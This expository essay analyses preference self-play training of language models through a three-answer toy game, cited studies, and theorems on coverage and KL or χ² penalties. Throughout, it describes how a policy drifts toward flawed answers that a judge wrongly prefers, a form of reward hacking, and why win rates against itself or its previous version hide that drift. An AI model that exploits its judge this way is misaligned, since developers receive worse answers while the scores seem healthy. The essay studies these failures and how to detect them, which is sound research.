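A judge can also do damage by getting a single comparison backwards. Suppose it wrongly prefers E to A, 0.7 to 0.3, but correctly prefers P to E, 0.7 to 0.3, and A to P, 0.8 to 0.2. Its verdicts form a cycle even though the true preference does not. The minimax winner is a mixture of 2/7 A, 2/7 P and 3/7 E, and its true win rate against the start is 0.42. The latest policy may circle around that mixture without settling, so the quality of the released model would depend partly on when training stopped.

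### How rarity delays the drift

The starting model in the first game wrote the empty answer once in a hundred tries. One might hope that a much rarer flaw would be safe. Suppose E begins at one in a million instead, with P taking up the difference. The early steps hardly change, because E was too rare to matter in them anyway. After that, the odds of E over A still grow by a factor of e^0.4 per step, and they have to make up a further factor of ten thousand. The extra time is

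ln(10,000) / 0.4 ≈ 23 steps

E's share now passes 90 percent at step 42 instead of step 19. Each further tenfold reduction in E's starting share delays this by only about six steps, because the growth is exponential.

The delay also makes the failure harder to anticipate. From step 8 to step 26, more than 98 percent of the model's answers are accurate, and its true win rate against the starting model stays close to 0.71. Anyone who evaluated the model during those steps, even with a perfect measure of quality, would correctly conclude that training had worked up to that point.

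Hosseini and colleagues prove a guarantee that shows why a low average error is not very reassuring here. They measure how far a policy is from optimal by subtracting its worst true win rate from the best true win rate any opponent can achieve against it. This gap is at most three times the product of two numbers for one of their methods, and at most five times that product for the other. The first number is the judge's root-mean-square error on pairs of answers from the starting model. The second measures coverage and, in a game like this, equals one divided by the probability of the rarest answer. With E at 1 percent, the coverage number is 100, but judge 1's error is only about 0.06, because a rare answer adds almost nothing to the average error however badly the judge misjudges it. Even the tighter bound is then more than 17, which rules out nothing because the gap can never exceed 1.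 The actual gap for a policy that always writes E is 0.8.

An answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero never appears, because the update only multiplies each share by a positive number. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, for a related update, that any answer the reference policy can produce keeps a positive probability. The same is true here, so in the first game A never quite disappears, and a developer who repaired the judge late in the run could in principle recover it by the same slow growth that brought E to the top.

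A probability of exactly zero would keep a model from drifting toward an answer, but language models normally assign some probability, however tiny, to every sequence of tokens. Exact zeros arise mainly when the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens. The exact update assumes that training samples every answer with a nonzero probability, but in practice, whether a tiny probability matters depends on whether training ever samples that answer.

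### From three answers to a language model

The exact update uses every possible answer and its true win rate. Real training, as in the method of Wu and colleagues, uses only the few answers that the model writes to each prompt. If it writes five, an answer with probability 0.01 appears among them about one time in twenty. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, trained this way with five answers to each of roughly 20,000 prompts per round. An answer with a probability of one in a million would then have about a one in ten chance of appearing in the first round. Chance can therefore delay the drift well beyond 23 steps or start it early.

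Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, measured what affects the timing of takeover in a related setting. They carried out 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems, using two small models and environments with known loopholes, and recorded the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited a loophole. In the three-answer game with judge 1, a higher starting share of E always brings the takeover forward if the ratio of A to P stays the same, but in the coding runs some models that exploited the loophole more often at the start took much longer to be dominated by it. Takeover came earlier with more samples per prompt and with prompts arranged from easy to hard. The learning rate also affected the timing.

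Repeated runs of the same recipe also diverged. When the researchers used the median of five real runs to predict the median of five others with identical settings, the average error was 24 percent. Their simulator, fitted to runs of the smaller model, predicted the larger model's median to within 11 percent. Like the three-answer game, it tracks the shares of correct, exploiting and other answers for each prompt, but it adds a term that lets results on one prompt change behaviour on another. The runs used coding tasks where automatic checks scored single answers and there was no opposing copy, so they test the game's account of growth from a small share but not its account of the opponent.

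That extra term points to the largest simplification in the game. There, A and E affect each other only through the comparisons. In a language model the same parameters produce every answer, so training on one answer changes the probability of others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze this effect for a fixed verifier that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. Since both kinds earn the same reward, the multiplicative update would leave their ratio unchanged. With shared parameters the ratio can move, and Moya and colleagues give its rate of change exactly. Let z be the log-odds of an accepted wrong answer over a correct one, let p be the acceptance rate (no longer the share of P), and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Then

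dz/dt = p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖²]

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in parameter space that most increase the probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers, respectively. The first term in the brackets, called leakage, is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. For example, a model that learns to write longer and more confident explanations might improve at both A and E, but more at E. The second term is never negative and, for given directions, grows with q, so errors are more likely to increase further when they are already common.

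Leakage can speed up the drift in the three-answer game or slow it down. If training on accurate answers also teaches the model to write impressive empty ones, E's share grows even in the early steps, when its judged win rate is lower than A's. Starting E at a very small probability then gives somewhat less protection, because E can gain even when the model never samples it. If learning to be accurate makes the model less likely to write empty answers, leakage is negative, and it can reverse E's growth when it outweighs the second term.

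The game also leaves out the KL penalty, which is easy to put back. With the starting model as the reference μ, the equilibrium satisfies

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ)

and one can solve this numerically for judge 1. At τ = 0.1, E's share is 11 percent and the true win rate against the start is 0.62. At τ = 0.05, E's share is 43 percent and the model is slightly worse than the one it started from, at 0.48. At τ = 0.02, E's share is 79 percent and the true win rate is 0.29. A very strong penalty is safe but achieves little: at τ = 1 the true win rate is only 0.52.

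The best setting, near τ = 0.12, also gives about 0.62. This is a little below the peak of 0.67 in the run without a penalty, but unlike that peak, it lasts as long as training does. However, a developer can't tell the right value of τ from the judge's verdicts, and one who chose τ = 0.05 would end up with a worse model despite the penalty.

Tang and colleagues make the same case for a penalty with a game in which each player chooses a single number and the training objective is a distorted version of the true one. Without a penalty, the players move toward the equilibrium of the distorted game. A well-tuned penalty for moving away from the starting point stops them partway, near the true equilibrium. This works because Tang and colleagues place the true equilibrium between the starting point and the distorted equilibrium. The three-answer game is similar because its starting model rarely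 writes E. If the starting model had already written E often, the penalty would have kept it near the flaw.

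## What a moving opponent hides

In the run with judge 1, the model ends up writing almost only empty answers. A developer who watched only the training scores would not notice, because those scores compare the model with itself or with its version from one update earlier. Both comparisons give a score of at least one half, however bad the answers are.

### Why the scores look healthy

Take two independent answers, y and y', from the same policy π. Swapping their names changes nothing, so P(y ≻ y' | x) and P(y' ≻ y | x) have the same average, which is P(π ≻ π). By the symmetry rule, the two averages add up to one:

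P(π ≻ π) + P(π ≻ π) = 1, so P(π ≻ π) = ½

The proof assumes only that the judge is symmetric, so it also holds for the true preference. A model that writes only accurate answers, only empty ones or only random characters wins half its comparisons with itself, even if well-informed people do the judging. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) tabulate game-playing policies against one another and subtract one half from each win rate, so every entry on the diagonal, where a policy plays itself, is zero.

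The same thing happens in a real training log. When a symmetric judge compares K answers to a prompt with one another, the two scores in each pair add up to one, so the average win rate is one half on every prompt. Wu and colleagues use this average in their method to replace a normalizing term that is hard to compute with the constant η/2.

Comparing each version with the previous one seems more informative. But the exact update picks the policy π' that maximizes η · P(π' ≻ π) − D_KL(π' ‖ π), and one of the options is to keep π. That option has a value of η/2, since its win rate is one half and its divergence is zero. The new policy must do at least as well:

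η · P(π_next ≻ π) − D_KL(π_next ‖ π) ≥ η/2

P(π_next ≻ π) ≥ ½ + D_KL(π_next ‖ π)/η ≥ ½

According to the judge, then, every update that changes the policy at all is an improvement. The same argument applies to the self-play algorithm that *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) takes as its starting point. Taking logarithms of the update formula gives an exact version:

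P(π_next ≻ π) = ½ + [D_KL(π_next ‖ π) + D_KL(π ‖ π_next)]/η

So the win rate over the previous version measures how far the policy moved in that round, but not the direction it moved or the total distance it has travelled.

The inequality holds only for the exact update. In practice, sampling noise can push the result below one half. A second penalty toward the starting model can do the same, because the best update may then lower the judged win rate somewhat to move the model back toward its starting point. A result below one half therefore doesn't prove that the answers got worse.

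### Four measurements of one run

The table follows the run with judge 1 from the previous section. The first three measurements use the judge, and the last uses the true preference.

| Step | Judge: against itself | Judge: against previous version | Judge: against starting model | Truth: against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.539 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
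| 6 | 0.50 | 0.515 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.511 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 13 | 0.50 | 0.520 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.516 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| 19 | 0.50 | 0.508 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.501 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

The first measurement does not detect the empty answer taking over at all. The second is worse during the takeover because it is misleading. It falls to 0.510 at step 8, then rises to 0.520 at step 14, when the empty answer is replacing the accurate one fastest. Under the true preference, the version at step 14 wins only 46 percent of comparisons with the version at step 13, but a developer who saw the rise might think the model was improving faster again.

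Even with perfect judges, detecting a decline by comparing neighbouring versions takes many comparisons. Distinguishing a 46 percent win rate from 50 percent with reasonable confidence takes more than 600. For small steps, the gap from 50 percent is roughly proportional to the step size η, so a tenfold smaller η would require about a hundred times as many comparisons.

The third measurement, the judged win rate against the starting model, does give a hint of the drift. It peaks at 0.69 at step 8 and then slips to 0.63, but it falls slowly and stays well above one half throughout. Between steps 8 and 13, the judged win rate drops by about 0.02, while the true win rate drops from 0.65 to 0.49. With 800 comparisons, the standard error of a single win rate is nearly 0.02, so a developer could easily attribute the early part of the fall to chance.

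This hint also depends on the starting model being mediocre. If the developer decides that the starting model has become too easy an opponent and switches to the checkpoint from step 7, the judged win rate rises during the decline, from 0.58 at step 13 to 0.68 at step 25. With a judge built on a reward model, there would be no hint even against the starting model. Each update shifts probability toward answers with higher rewards, so the judged win rate against any frozen model can only go up.

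Only the fourth measurement shows the failure clearly, and it requires a substitute for the true preference, such as careful human comparisons or, for math problems, an answer key.

### The alarm in reward training

Ordinary training against a reward model has an advantage here because it scores every answer on a fixed scale. The gains from successive updates add up, and the developer sees a rising curve. Win rates against successive opponents don't add up this way, because the win rate starts again from one half with each new opponent.

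Suppose a reward model scores plain answers (P) at 0, accurate answers (A) at 1.39 and empty answers (E) at 2.23. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores reproduce judge 1's preferences for A over P and for E over A. The starting model has an average reward of 0.44. Replacing nearly all its plain answers with accurate ones would raise the average to about 1.39, while replacing them with empty ones would raise it to about 2.23. A developer who knows that trusted, carefully written answers score about 1.4 would have good reason to read the model's answers once the average passes 2.

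However, the first rise, of 0.95, is a real improvement and the second, of 0.84, is exploitation, and we cannot tell which is which from the numbers alone. A model that had learned to write better answers than the trusted ones would also exceed their score. The same problem arose in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where the small reward models' scores kept climbing after the gold score had begun to fall. An unusual rise is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of exploitation.

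A developer with a pairwise judge can get much the same warning by comparing the model's answers with a fixed set of trusted ones. Under judge 1, a model that matched accurate answers would win 50 percent of the time against them, and one that wrote only empty answers would win 70 percent. The scores that self-play produces during training have no fixed point of comparison. The trusted answers provide one, but they don't correct the judge's errors.

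### The Red Queen effect

Researchers who evolve competing robots and game-playing programs met the problem of the moving opponent decades ago, and they call it the Red Queen effect. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) trace the name to the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who argued in 1973 that a species must keep adapting as fast as its competitors just to hold its position. Van Valen took the name from Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

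A flat score can therefore mean that neither side is improving or that both are. Simione and Nolfi evolved simulated predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations and found that both populations' average scores stayed fairly stable. The final predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, which shows that both populations had improved a great deal.

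The simplest remedy is to test the current individual against its opponents' ancestors, as Simione and Nolfi did there. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced plots of such tests in the 1990s. *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, by Nolfi and Floreano, extended this to a master tournament, in which the best individual of each generation meets the best opponents of every generation, earlier and later. Ideally, the later generation wins almost every contest.

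In their own robot experiments, the predators could see, the prey could move twice as fast, and a contest ended when the predator touched the prey or time ran out. Averaged over ten runs of 100 generations, performance in the master tournament did not rise at all. The robots kept dropping good strategies for ones that beat the current opponent, then rediscovering the old ones later. The simplest cycle needs two strategies on each side: A1 beats B1, B2 beats A1, A2 beats B2, and B1 beats A2. After these four changes both sides are back where they began, even though each change beat the current opponent.

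Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, describe a similar case in backgammon. Their program made random changes to a neural network and moved the network a small distance toward the changed version whenever that version won at least three games out of four. They expected successful challenges to become rarer as the network improved, but they became more common. The network's win rate against PUBEVAL, a strong outside program, climbed from zero to about 33 percent by generation 20,000 and then faltered in places. Someone counting only challengers' victories would have seen accelerating progress while the outside test showed trouble. Blair and Pollack suspected that four games were too few to reject weak challengers, so they raised the requirement in stages to seven wins out of eight. After 100,000 generations the program won 40 percent of its games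 against PUBEVAL.

A master tournament compares every generation with every other, so the number of contests grows with the square of the number of generations. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon reduced the number of contests a hundredfold by testing only about every tenth champion. They also warned that a tournament within one run cannot establish that its winners are good in general, because robots may beat all their ancestors and still lose to robots with a different evolutionary history.

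*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), a comparison of training methods, calls progress local when it is against current opponents, historical when against earlier ones, and global when against all possible ones. Since nobody can test an agent against all possible opponents, the study estimates global progress with opponents from independent runs. It compared four methods in ten runs each. Robots improved over the long term under all four methods, but only one method produced robots that did consistently better the older their opponents were.

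### Tournaments under a shared judge

In all these experiments, something outside the competitors settles each contest. A predator either touches its prey or doesn't, and the rules of backgammon determine who has won. The scores are hard to interpret only because the opponent changes, so bringing back old opponents solves the problem.

In preference self-play, the judge decides each contest. If a developer runs a tournament with old versions of the model but keeps the same judge, the tournament repeats the judge's errors. The table shows the results for three versions from the run with judge 1.

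| Comparison | Win rate under judge 1 | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step 7 against step 0 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Step 25 against step 0 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Step 25 against step 7 | 0.68 | 0.14 |

Under judge 1, the version at step 25 beats both of the others. Up to that step, every version in the run beats every earlier one. Nolfi and Floreano hoped for this ideal result but did not get it. Here it occurs even though the model has become much worse. Under the true preference, the version at step 7 beats the final one 86 percent of the time.

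Testing against opponents from independent runs doesn't help either, as long as the judge stays the same. A model that always writes the empty answer is the minimax winner under judge 1, so no opponent from any run can beat it, and by this test it has made global progress.

Ancestor tests are still worth running because they can reveal cycling, which the win rate over the previous version cannot. They also give the weak hint in the third column of the earlier table. But a good result means only that the model has improved according to the judge.

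Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, apply their remedy to the judge. Their system searches for better AI agents, such as agents that write scientific papers, and for better reviewers at the same time. One reviewer stays fixed for a stretch of the search, and another replaces it only after scoring higher on a test. In its basic form, the test compares reviewers' verdicts with held-out human decisions to accept or reject papers. After a replacement, the system discards every score that depended on the old reviewer, because the two reviewers' scores are on different scales.

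This makes the reviewers comparable throughout the search, since the human decisions provide a fixed standard. The writers have no such standard, so Iacob and colleagues compared them afterwards using a panel of four fixed reviewers. The four accepted 5, 40, 86 and 31 percent of the best writer's papers, which shows that keeping a judge fixed doesn't make its acceptance rate an accurate measure of quality. All four accepted more of the best writer's papers than of the baseline writer's, which is better evidence of improvement than any single acceptance rate. The evidence would be stronger if people had read some of the papers, because four AI reviewers could share a blind spot.

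### Hiding a failure and causing one

Claiming that self-play hides a failure from measurement is different from claiming that training by self-play causes it. Testing the causal claim requires comparing the true win rates of two runs that differ only in whether the opponent changes during training.

In the three-answer game, the moving opponent causes the failure under judge 1, prevents it under judge 2, and changes only how fast it happens under a judge built on rewards.

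The model's win rate against itself is one half in all three cases, so it hides a decline just as completely when the opponent did not contribute to it. The fact that the usual scores did not show a decline is therefore not evidence that self-play caused it.

A frozen opponent doesn't guarantee that the developer will see the failure either. When the model trains against a frozen opponent under judge 2, its judged win rate climbs to about 0.73 while its true win rate ends at 0.24. The developer sees a clear rise measured against a fixed opponent, and the judge's errors alone are enough to hide the failure.

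Blair and Pollack describe another problem an opponent can cause, which they call collusion. Two learning players may settle into a narrow style of play in which each gets better at the positions the other keeps choosing. They may also draw every game or take turns handing each other easy wins. The drift toward the empty answer has a different cause, since each copy moves toward that answer because it wins more often. The copies cannot both gain by going easy on each other, because the two scores in a comparison always add up to one.

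The loss of the plain answers that had kept the accurate answer ahead under judge 1 does resemble the narrowing of play, though. Blair and Pollack suggest that backgammon avoids this narrowing partly because the dice keep forcing players into unfamiliar positions. When a language model samples only its own current answers, the only similar source of variety is the randomness of its sampling, which rarely brings back an answer whose probability has fallen close to zero.

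## Whether a moving opponent protects against the failure

In the three-answer game, a moving opponent caused the failure under one judge and prevented it under another. Several researchers still expect training a model against its own answers to be safer in general than training it to maximize a score. Their reasons differ, as does the evidence for each.

### Comparisons in place of scores

A policy can keep raising its score from a reward model, but its win rate against itself is always one half. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, argue that relative rewards resist reward hacking better than absolute ones because the target of the comparison moves with the policy. The most direct test of switching from scores to comparisons comes from image generation.

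Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, they sampled a group of eight images. Each image's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes images with a positive advantage more probable. When the rewards came from UnifiedReward, a model that scores one image at a time, the scores rose while the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. With HPSv2, another scorer, the colours became oversaturated and image quality collapsed at around step 160.

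Wang and colleagues then replaced the scores with win rates. A judge compared every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. The opponents were fresh samples from the current model, as in the self-play method of Wu and colleagues. The dark style no longer appeared, but this might have been because this version also used a better judge, UnifiedReward-Think. In a control run, Wang and colleagues went back to UnifiedReward and used its scores only to decide which of two images won. The table shows how well the images matched their prompts on two benchmarks.

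| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

The control run's images drifted much less toward the dark style, even though the same model ranked them. This is the best evidence that the form of the reward matters. However, Wang and colleagues show the reduced drift only in example images, and the automatic quality scores would not have revealed it. ImageReward, a scorer not used in training, rated the run with the dark drift above the starting model, 1.38 to 1.27. On UniGenBench, turning scores into win rates added only 0.7 points, and switching to the pairwise judge as well added another 5.1.

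Wang and colleagues attribute the drift to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores. If eight similar images all score between 3.00 and 3.02, dividing by that tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages. This is probably only part of the explanation, because they also divide win rates by their standard deviation, which makes a typical advantage as large with win rates as with scores. But an image that stands out from seven equal ones gets an advantage of about 2.6 with scores, while with win rates and a consistent ranking the best image gets about 1.5, however far ahead it is. Training on win rates therefore rewards an image less at each step for exploiting a flaw unusually well.

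The control also provides little evidence about moving opponents, because it compares rankings with score magnitudes. In both versions, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which changes with the policy, so even the run with scores rewarded images for being better than the model's other current images.

Comparing scores in pairs removes differences of scale but keeps the ranking, and a blind spot is an error in the ranking. If UnifiedReward always gave the darker of two images a higher score, the darkest of the eight would win all seven of its comparisons, whether its lead was 0.01 or 2. Turning scores into win rates might slow this kind of drift, but it would not reverse it. Wang and colleagues also flipped 10 percent of the pairwise verdicts at random, which lowered the UniGenBench score from 69.46 to 67.92, but random flips test the effect of noise rather than blind spots.

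### Comparisons between stories

Motwani and colleagues tested comparisons by training Qwen3-4B to write short stories, eight for each prompt, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The judge compared each pair of stories on one criterion at a time, such as the coherence of the plot. They added a new criterion every 100 steps until there were 13, and the newest always carried half the weight. They trained a baseline model on absolute scores for a fixed set of criteria.

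The model trained on scores repeated phrases more than the starting model did, and the model trained on comparisons repeated them less. They scored 13.58, 11.51 and 7.52 respectively on a measure of repetition where lower is better. Some of the score-trained model's stories also contained stray strings of symbols mid-sentence. Repetition is a useful check because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But the two training runs differed in their schedule of criteria as well as in the type of reward, so the figures don't show how much the comparisons contributed.

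Another test separates these two changes. GPT-5.2 compared each model's stories with those of the starting model.

| | All criteria from the start | Criteria added one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparisons | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement here came from comparisons. On a second writing benchmark, with all criteria present from the start, they raised the win rate from 61.1 to 68.2 percent, although the Elo rating, a measure of strength that the benchmark also calculates from comparisons, fell slightly. Three professional annotators preferred the full method's stories to those of the starting model 70.5 percent of the time. They did not rate the other versions, so the evidence that comparisons work better than scores comes from a model's judgment.

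Comparisons did not stop models from over-optimizing. Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion for 200 steps to decide how long each stage should last. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. The criterion may have been too narrow even if the judge applied it correctly, in which case the decline was not caused by a blind spot. Still, the need to keep adding criteria suggests that competing against fresh samples was not enough protection.

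Their theory shows what does decide whether a round of self-play helps. Let Q(y) be the true quality of an answer, and let y and y' be two independent answers from the current policy. They define the gap

Gap(π) = average of (Q(y) − Q(y')) · P(y ≻ y')

This is how much quality improves, on average, if the judge picks one of the two answers instead of chance. They prove that a small self-play update with step size η changes average quality by

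(η/2) · Gap(π) + terms of order η²

The gap can fall to zero because the policy's answers no longer differ in quality or because the judge can no longer tell which is better. It becomes negative when the judge's mistakes outweigh its correct choices, with each choice weighted by the difference in quality between the answers.

The three-answer game illustrates the last case. Each answer's quality is measured by its true win rate against the starting model, which is 0.71 for the accurate answer, 0.41 for the plain one and 0.24 for the empty one. Under judge 1, the gap starts positive, at 0.036, because most of the comparisons that matter are between accurate and plain answers, and the judge gets those right. The gap is almost exactly zero by step 6, when the true win rate peaks, and negative after that. The reward was always a win rate against current opponents, but it improved the model only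 while the judge's correct choices outweighed its errors.

### Stronger opponents

Under judge 2, the empty answer no longer had an advantage once the opponent stopped writing weak answers. If most tricks work only against weak answers, training against the current model should protect against the failure better than training against a fixed early one.

Munos and colleagues published an early comparison of moving and fixed opponents. They trained a model to summarize online posts, with a 3-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. The judge was trained on about 93,000 human comparisons and matched human preferences on about 78 percent of a test set. The opponent was a blend of the current policy and the fixed starting model, set by a number β that ranged from 0 (only the current policy, which is pure self-play) to 1 (only the starting model). Every run lasted 10,000 steps and used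 the same KL penalty toward the starting model. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, then compared the results in place of people.

| Starting model's weight in the opponent (β) | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the self-play model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 49.9% |
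| 0.625 | 98.2% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 31.0% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 21.1% |

The model with the fixed opponent lost 79 percent of its comparisons with the self-play model. Including a little of the starting model in the blend helped, but the results rose and fell between β = 0.125 and β = 0.5, so small differences in this range could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the models beat the starting model about equally often, and only comparisons between the trained models show how much they differ.

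This result supports moving opponents as a training method, but it is weaker evidence that they protect against a judge's errors. The fixed-opponent model still won 94 percent of its comparisons with the starting model, so it had not learned a trick like the one under judge 2, where the true win rate ended at 0.24. It may have improved less simply because, once a model beats its opponent almost every time, its good and very good answers earn nearly the same reward. A stronger opponent restores the difference in reward.

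Self-play also seems to have fitted its own judge too closely. Munos and colleagues compared the self-play model with one that they had trained on a reward model in the usual way. The self-play model won 74 percent of the time when scored by the judge used in self-play, with the KL penalty included, but 49 percent when judged by PaLM 2. Part of this difference could come from the penalty, because the two models may have moved different distances from the starting model. The rest would be improvement only by the training judge's standard.

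When the trick also beats good answers, a stronger opponent makes matters worse, as it did under judge 1. Adding some of the starting model to the opponent might seem a sensible compromise, since it would bring back the plain answers that kept the accurate answer ahead. But Munos and colleagues don't draw some answers from one model and some from the other. They blend the two models' probabilities geometrically at each token, the unit of text that a model writes in one step:

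log π_opponent = (1 − β) · log π_current + β · log μ + constant

An answer that the current policy almost never gives stays rare in such a blend. Suppose the current policy nearly always gives the accurate answer and gives the plain one once in a million times, while the starting model gives the plain one 69 percent of the time. If the same formula applies to whole answers, the plain answer makes up only about 6 percent of the opponent's answers at β = 0.75. Drawing three quarters of the opponent's answers directly from the starting model would raise that share to 52 percent, just above the 50 percent the accurate answer needs to stay ahead under judge 1.

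### Opponents that can answer back

An opponent could also protect the judge by pointing out errors that the judge would otherwise miss. This can happen in debate, where two models argue for different answers in front of a judge, and each can read and dispute the other's argument. A false claim is risky because the opponent can win by exposing it.

Preference self-play has no step for pointing out flaws in the opposing answer. The model writes two separate answers to the same prompt, and the judge then chooses between them. In the bridge example, the judge is never told that the empty answer gives no reason. At most, seeing the two answers side by side might help an attentive judge notice that the reason is missing.

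Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested debate training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their debaters argued over questions about a story that the judge could not read in full. As training made the debaters better at winning, the judge's accuracy against the answer key rose by about four percentage points. The researchers also trained a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent, which brought no such improvement. The contrast suggests that the opponent's arguments caused the improvement, though it was small.

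Debate still depends on the judge recognizing a good rebuttal, and a judge that favours confident phrasing could side with a confident but false objection. Debate's advantage over preference self-play is that it gives the judge new information about the answer being judged. In preference self-play, a stronger opponent provides only a stronger alternative answer, and if the judge still prefers the flawed one, nothing in the comparison corrects the judge's mistake.

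### What the judge has to know about opponents

An unbeatable policy must hold up against every possible opponent, including ones that write answers missing from the judge's training data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much harder this makes the judge's task.

The coverage coefficient measures how well data from a policy μ cover another policy π. It is the largest value of π(y)/μ(y) over all answers y. If half the answers in the data are of one kind, a policy that always writes that kind has a coefficient of 2. When a single reward per answer explains all preferences, it is enough for the data to cover one good policy well. Under some technical conditions, a method by Huang and colleagues then comes close to such a policy as the data grow, even if the data cover other policies badly.

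They prove that this is impossible for general preferences. To state the result, they rescale the true preference to ℓ = 2P* − 1, which is 1 for a certain win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a certain loss. The duality gap of a policy is

DG(π) = max over π' of ℓ(π', π) − min over π' of ℓ(π, π')

The duality gap is zero exactly when no opponent beats the policy more than half the time. The theorem describes two problems that differ only in the true preference. In each, the data cover a minimax winner with a coefficient of at most 2. Yet for any learning algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the two problems. This bound holds even if the algorithm is given both preference functions and told that one of them is the true one. A gap of 1/8 means that some opponent truly wins about 53 percent of the time.

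The proof uses four answers, a, b, c and d. People are indifferent among a, b and c, so only comparisons with d matter.

| Comparison | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| a against d | Tie | d always wins |
| b against d | d always wins | Tie |
| c against d | c always wins | d always wins |

In the first problem, no opponent can beat a policy that always writes a. In the second, no opponent can beat one that always writes b. Suppose half the answers in the data are a and half are b. Both unbeatable policies then have a coverage coefficient of 2, but d never appears, so the data look the same in both problems. The developer therefore cannot tell whether to write a or b, however many labels they collect from this source.

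A moving opponent can't prevent this failure, because the theorem applies to every algorithm that learns from the data, including self-play. If the model starts to write d during self-play, the judge's comparisons of d with the other answers are only guesses. Self-play produces more comparisons but no new human labels. With a reward model, an answer's quality is a single number, which comparisons with familiar answers can reveal. But under general preferences, quality depends on the answer's result against each opponent, and the data may not include the deciding result.

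### When the data are good enough

Huang and colleagues also prove a positive result, for a method that uses self-play. It fits a preference model to the data and then updates the policy repeatedly, each time against an answer from the current policy. Its penalty for leaving the starting model adds a second divergence to the usual KL divergence:

D_χ²(π ‖ μ) = ½ · (Σ π(y)²/μ(y) − 1), summed over all answers y

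The method works if the data cover an opponent that does almost as well against the final policy as the strongest possible opponent, even if the strongest one lies outside the data. This requirement is weaker than covering every policy but stronger than covering the minimax winner alone. The four-answer example does not meet it. In the first problem, a policy that splits its answers evenly between a and b loses 75 percent of its comparisons with d, while no opponent that writes only a, b or c does better than tie with it.

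The extra χ² divergence matters because it grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy adopts rare answers. If the starting model gives an answer one time in a million and the new policy always gives it, the KL divergence is about 14, but the χ² divergence is about 500,000. One can solve for the equilibrium for judge 1 in the three-answer game under each penalty, using the same coefficient.

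| Coefficient | Penalty | Share of empty answers | True win rate against the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | KL alone | 43% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | KL plus χ² | 5% | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | KL alone | 79% | 0.29 |
| 0.02 | KL plus χ² | 12% | 0.66 |

At its best setting, the combined penalty reaches about 0.67, compared with 0.62 for KL alone. A poor choice of coefficient also hurts it much less. The combined penalty works well here because the flawed answer was rare in the starting model and the good answer was common. If the good answer had been rare, the penalty would have held back real improvement just as strongly.

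Huang and colleagues tested only the simpler version of the method, which learns directly from a fixed set of preferences and has no opponent. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarize posts and asked GPT-4o to compare its summaries with a baseline. After one pass through the data with a common setting of the penalty, the new method won 56.5 percent of comparisons and DPO won 55.8 percent. With a penalty ten times weaker and four passes, the new method still won 51.6 percent, while DPO won 0.5 percent. The penalty clearly limited over-optimization in that setting, but the experiments did not test whether it does the same in self-play.

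### Hedging against the judge's errors

The example by Hosseini and colleagues showed that the judge's minimax winner is not always the safest policy. A robust policy does as well as possible under the worst true preference consistent with what the developer knows.

In the four-answer example, suppose a developer guesses that the first problem is the real one and trains the model always to write a. If the second problem is real, an opponent that writes d wins every time. A policy that hedges by writing a and b equally often loses at most 75 percent of its comparisons in either problem. The best hedge writes b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each. It loses at most 62.5 percent in either problem, so hedging removes most of the possible loss but cannot bring the worst case down to 50 percent.

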